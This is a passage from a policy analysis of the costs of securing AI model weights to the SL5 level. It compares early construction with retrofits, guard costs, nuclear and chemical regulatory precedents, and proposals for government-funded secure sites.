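With these assumptions, waiting is cheapest if the probability is below 11 per cent, preparation is cheapest between 11 and 52 per cent, and full protection is cheapest above that. Preparation therefore seems the best choice for a developer that is unsure. The calculation ignores interest, which would favour waiting because later spending costs less in today's money. It also ignores the risk of theft during a retrofit, when the developer has decided that its models need protection but does not yet have it.

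Designing security in from the start could also reduce guard costs. Sandia National Laboratories is developing a method for comparing the construction cost, running cost and effectiveness of security features designed into new nuclear plants. At an AI site, a layout that removes one round-the-clock guard post at police pay saves $490,000 a year, which would justify up to $3.8 million of extra building work at an annual capital charge of 13 per cent.

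The main risk of building early is that the standard may change. Thiergart and colleagues expect to refine their draft significantly and say new evidence may alter its requirements. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the most common security standards were not designed for sites that train AI models. It recommends adapting existing standards, so some new requirements may resemble current ones. Full early protection is cheaper than a retrofit if the probability of needing it is above 24 per cent. If there is a one-in-four chance that a change makes the early work useless, that threshold rises to 31 per cent.

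Changes at nuclear sites have varied widely in cost. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, estimated that a later set of security rules would cost the industry $115.7 million once and $38.7 million a year. Across 61 plants, that averages $1.9 million each, plus $0.6 million each per year. The Department of Energy is spending $10.35 billion to replace a uranium building in Tennessee that no longer meets modern construction, nuclear safety and security standards. Security is only one reason for the replacement, and much of the money pays for uranium-processing equipment.

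An AI developer can limit the risk by putting off the parts that are most likely to change. Spare floor space, strong foundations and wide service routes would be useful under almost any standard. Shielded racks can wait until the standard and the next servers are settled.

### Why other industries did not rely on the market

AI developers already have reasons to pay for security, since a thief could take a model worth billions, but governments need to judge whether those reasons are strong enough. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examines security rules for US industries including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. Regulators and industry groups introduced those rules because they believed market forces would not produce adequate protection.

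The reasons varied by industry. An electricity company with poor security can destabilise a grid that many others share. A chemical plant or reactor can harm people who have no say in its security budget, and more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. When a hospital loses health records, the patients they belong to suffer. Competition made underinvestment more likely, because a company that spent heavily on security had less money for everything else.

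The argument about harm to outsiders seems the most relevant to AI. If a rival state steals a model and uses it for cyberattacks, the victims may have no connection with the developer. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that there is little precedent for such harm, so the case for regulation depends on how dangerous policymakers expect future models to be. They explain why authorities intervened but not how well intervention worked, and they had too little public data to tell which of the existing schemes produced the best security.

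Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches for AI. The last column of the table is an inference from how each would work.

| Approach | Security achieved | Burden on industry | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | Developers, with public money for inspectors |
| Approval required for government customers | Medium | Medium | Developers that want federal contracts |
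| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Low | Participating developers |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | Each developer, with some public help |

Mandatory rules need money and staff to work. The US office that enforces health-data rules lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints increased. The federal programme that approves cloud services fell so far behind that some agencies used unapproved ones. A similar backlog in approving AI sites could cost developers far more than the inspections, and tempt them to open sites without approval.

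Rules can also lapse after companies have paid to comply. The law behind the chemical-site standards expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce them. An AI developer that builds to a mandatory standard runs the same risk, while competitors that build later may avoid the cost.

### A national programme and the total cost of SL5

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes a national effort lasting two to three years. Government agencies would fund research into secure chips and software, help screen staff and regularly test developers' defences with simulated attacks. They would also study the feasibility of SL5 data centres and build small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. If the pilots succeeded, the Department of Defense or Department of Energy would lead construction of full-scale sites. The government would own these sites, and public-private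 partnerships would operate them, as they do the national laboratories.

The proposal justifies public involvement by citing harm to outsiders and competitive pressure, two problems familiar from the older industries. For example, a hidden flaw that a foreign state plans to exploit in a war does not reduce a company's peacetime profits. The proposal's authors helped write RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, so they are not neutral about SL5, but both arguments are sound.

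IFP estimates that the full-scale sites would require "tens of billions in funding". This appears to be the only published total for SL5 construction. IFP doesn't state the number of sites, their capacity or whether the total includes chips. At Epoch AI's prices, an ordinary one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, so most of IFP's total could be the normal price of a single large site. If security added 10 per cent to the cost of that site's building, land and utility works, the increase would be only $1.2 billion. There appears to be no published estimate of how much SL5 security alone would add to the price of a site.

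### Objections to mandatory security and public ownership

Strict requirements would be hardest on small developers, because many security costs do not shrink with the site. Four permanent guard posts cost about $1.5 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of the yearly cost of the 100 MW hall. At a 10 MW hall, the same posts would take 1.8 per cent, and a nuclear-sized force of 148 guards would take 18 per cent. Designers of small nuclear reactors have the same problem. Sandia National Laboratories' *Security by Design Light Water Small Modular Reactor* (2026) describes construction and security requirements as "cost prohibitive" and examines using armed responders from outside the plant. The five-minute alarm limit makes it difficult for an isolated AI hall to use outside responders, but several small developers could share a secure campus and its guards. Rules could also exempt developers whose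 models are not dangerous enough to need SL5.

Mitch and colleagues also warn that strict rules could slow research even at large companies and help foreign competitors. A domestic mandate would stop US developers from undercutting each other on security, but it would not apply to competitors abroad. The size of this disadvantage depends mostly on how much secure offices slow researchers down, which nobody appears to have measured. Weak security also carries a competitive risk, because a developer that loses its research to a foreign rival loses its lead.

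Government ownership would make developers dependent on public budgets and officials, and it could also be slow. The Department of Energy's uranium project is due to finish in January 2032 after repeated overruns, which the department attributes partly to contractors, supply shortages and its own optimistic planning. If the loss from delay grows in proportion to capacity, opening a one-gigawatt AI site a year late would cost about $5.4 billion, more than four times the $1.2 billion security premium. Public ownership would not guarantee security either, because foreign actors frequently breach high-security government systems, according to IAPS.

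A premium of 4 to 7 per cent seems affordable for a large developer, and it would protect the developer's own property. Phillips-Robins and colleagues oppose spending public money on cheaper electricity or tax cuts for such a lucrative industry, and the same reasoning applies to walls and guards. The case for public funding is stronger for work that benefits every developer, such as writing a standard, building pilot sites and researching how to stop chips from leaking signals.

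Developers may not be able to buy everything SL5 requires. Thiergart and colleagues say that developers may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws to vet staff well enough against the attackers the paper considers. A government that wants private companies to reach SL5 would have to provide this help even if the companies paid for all the construction.
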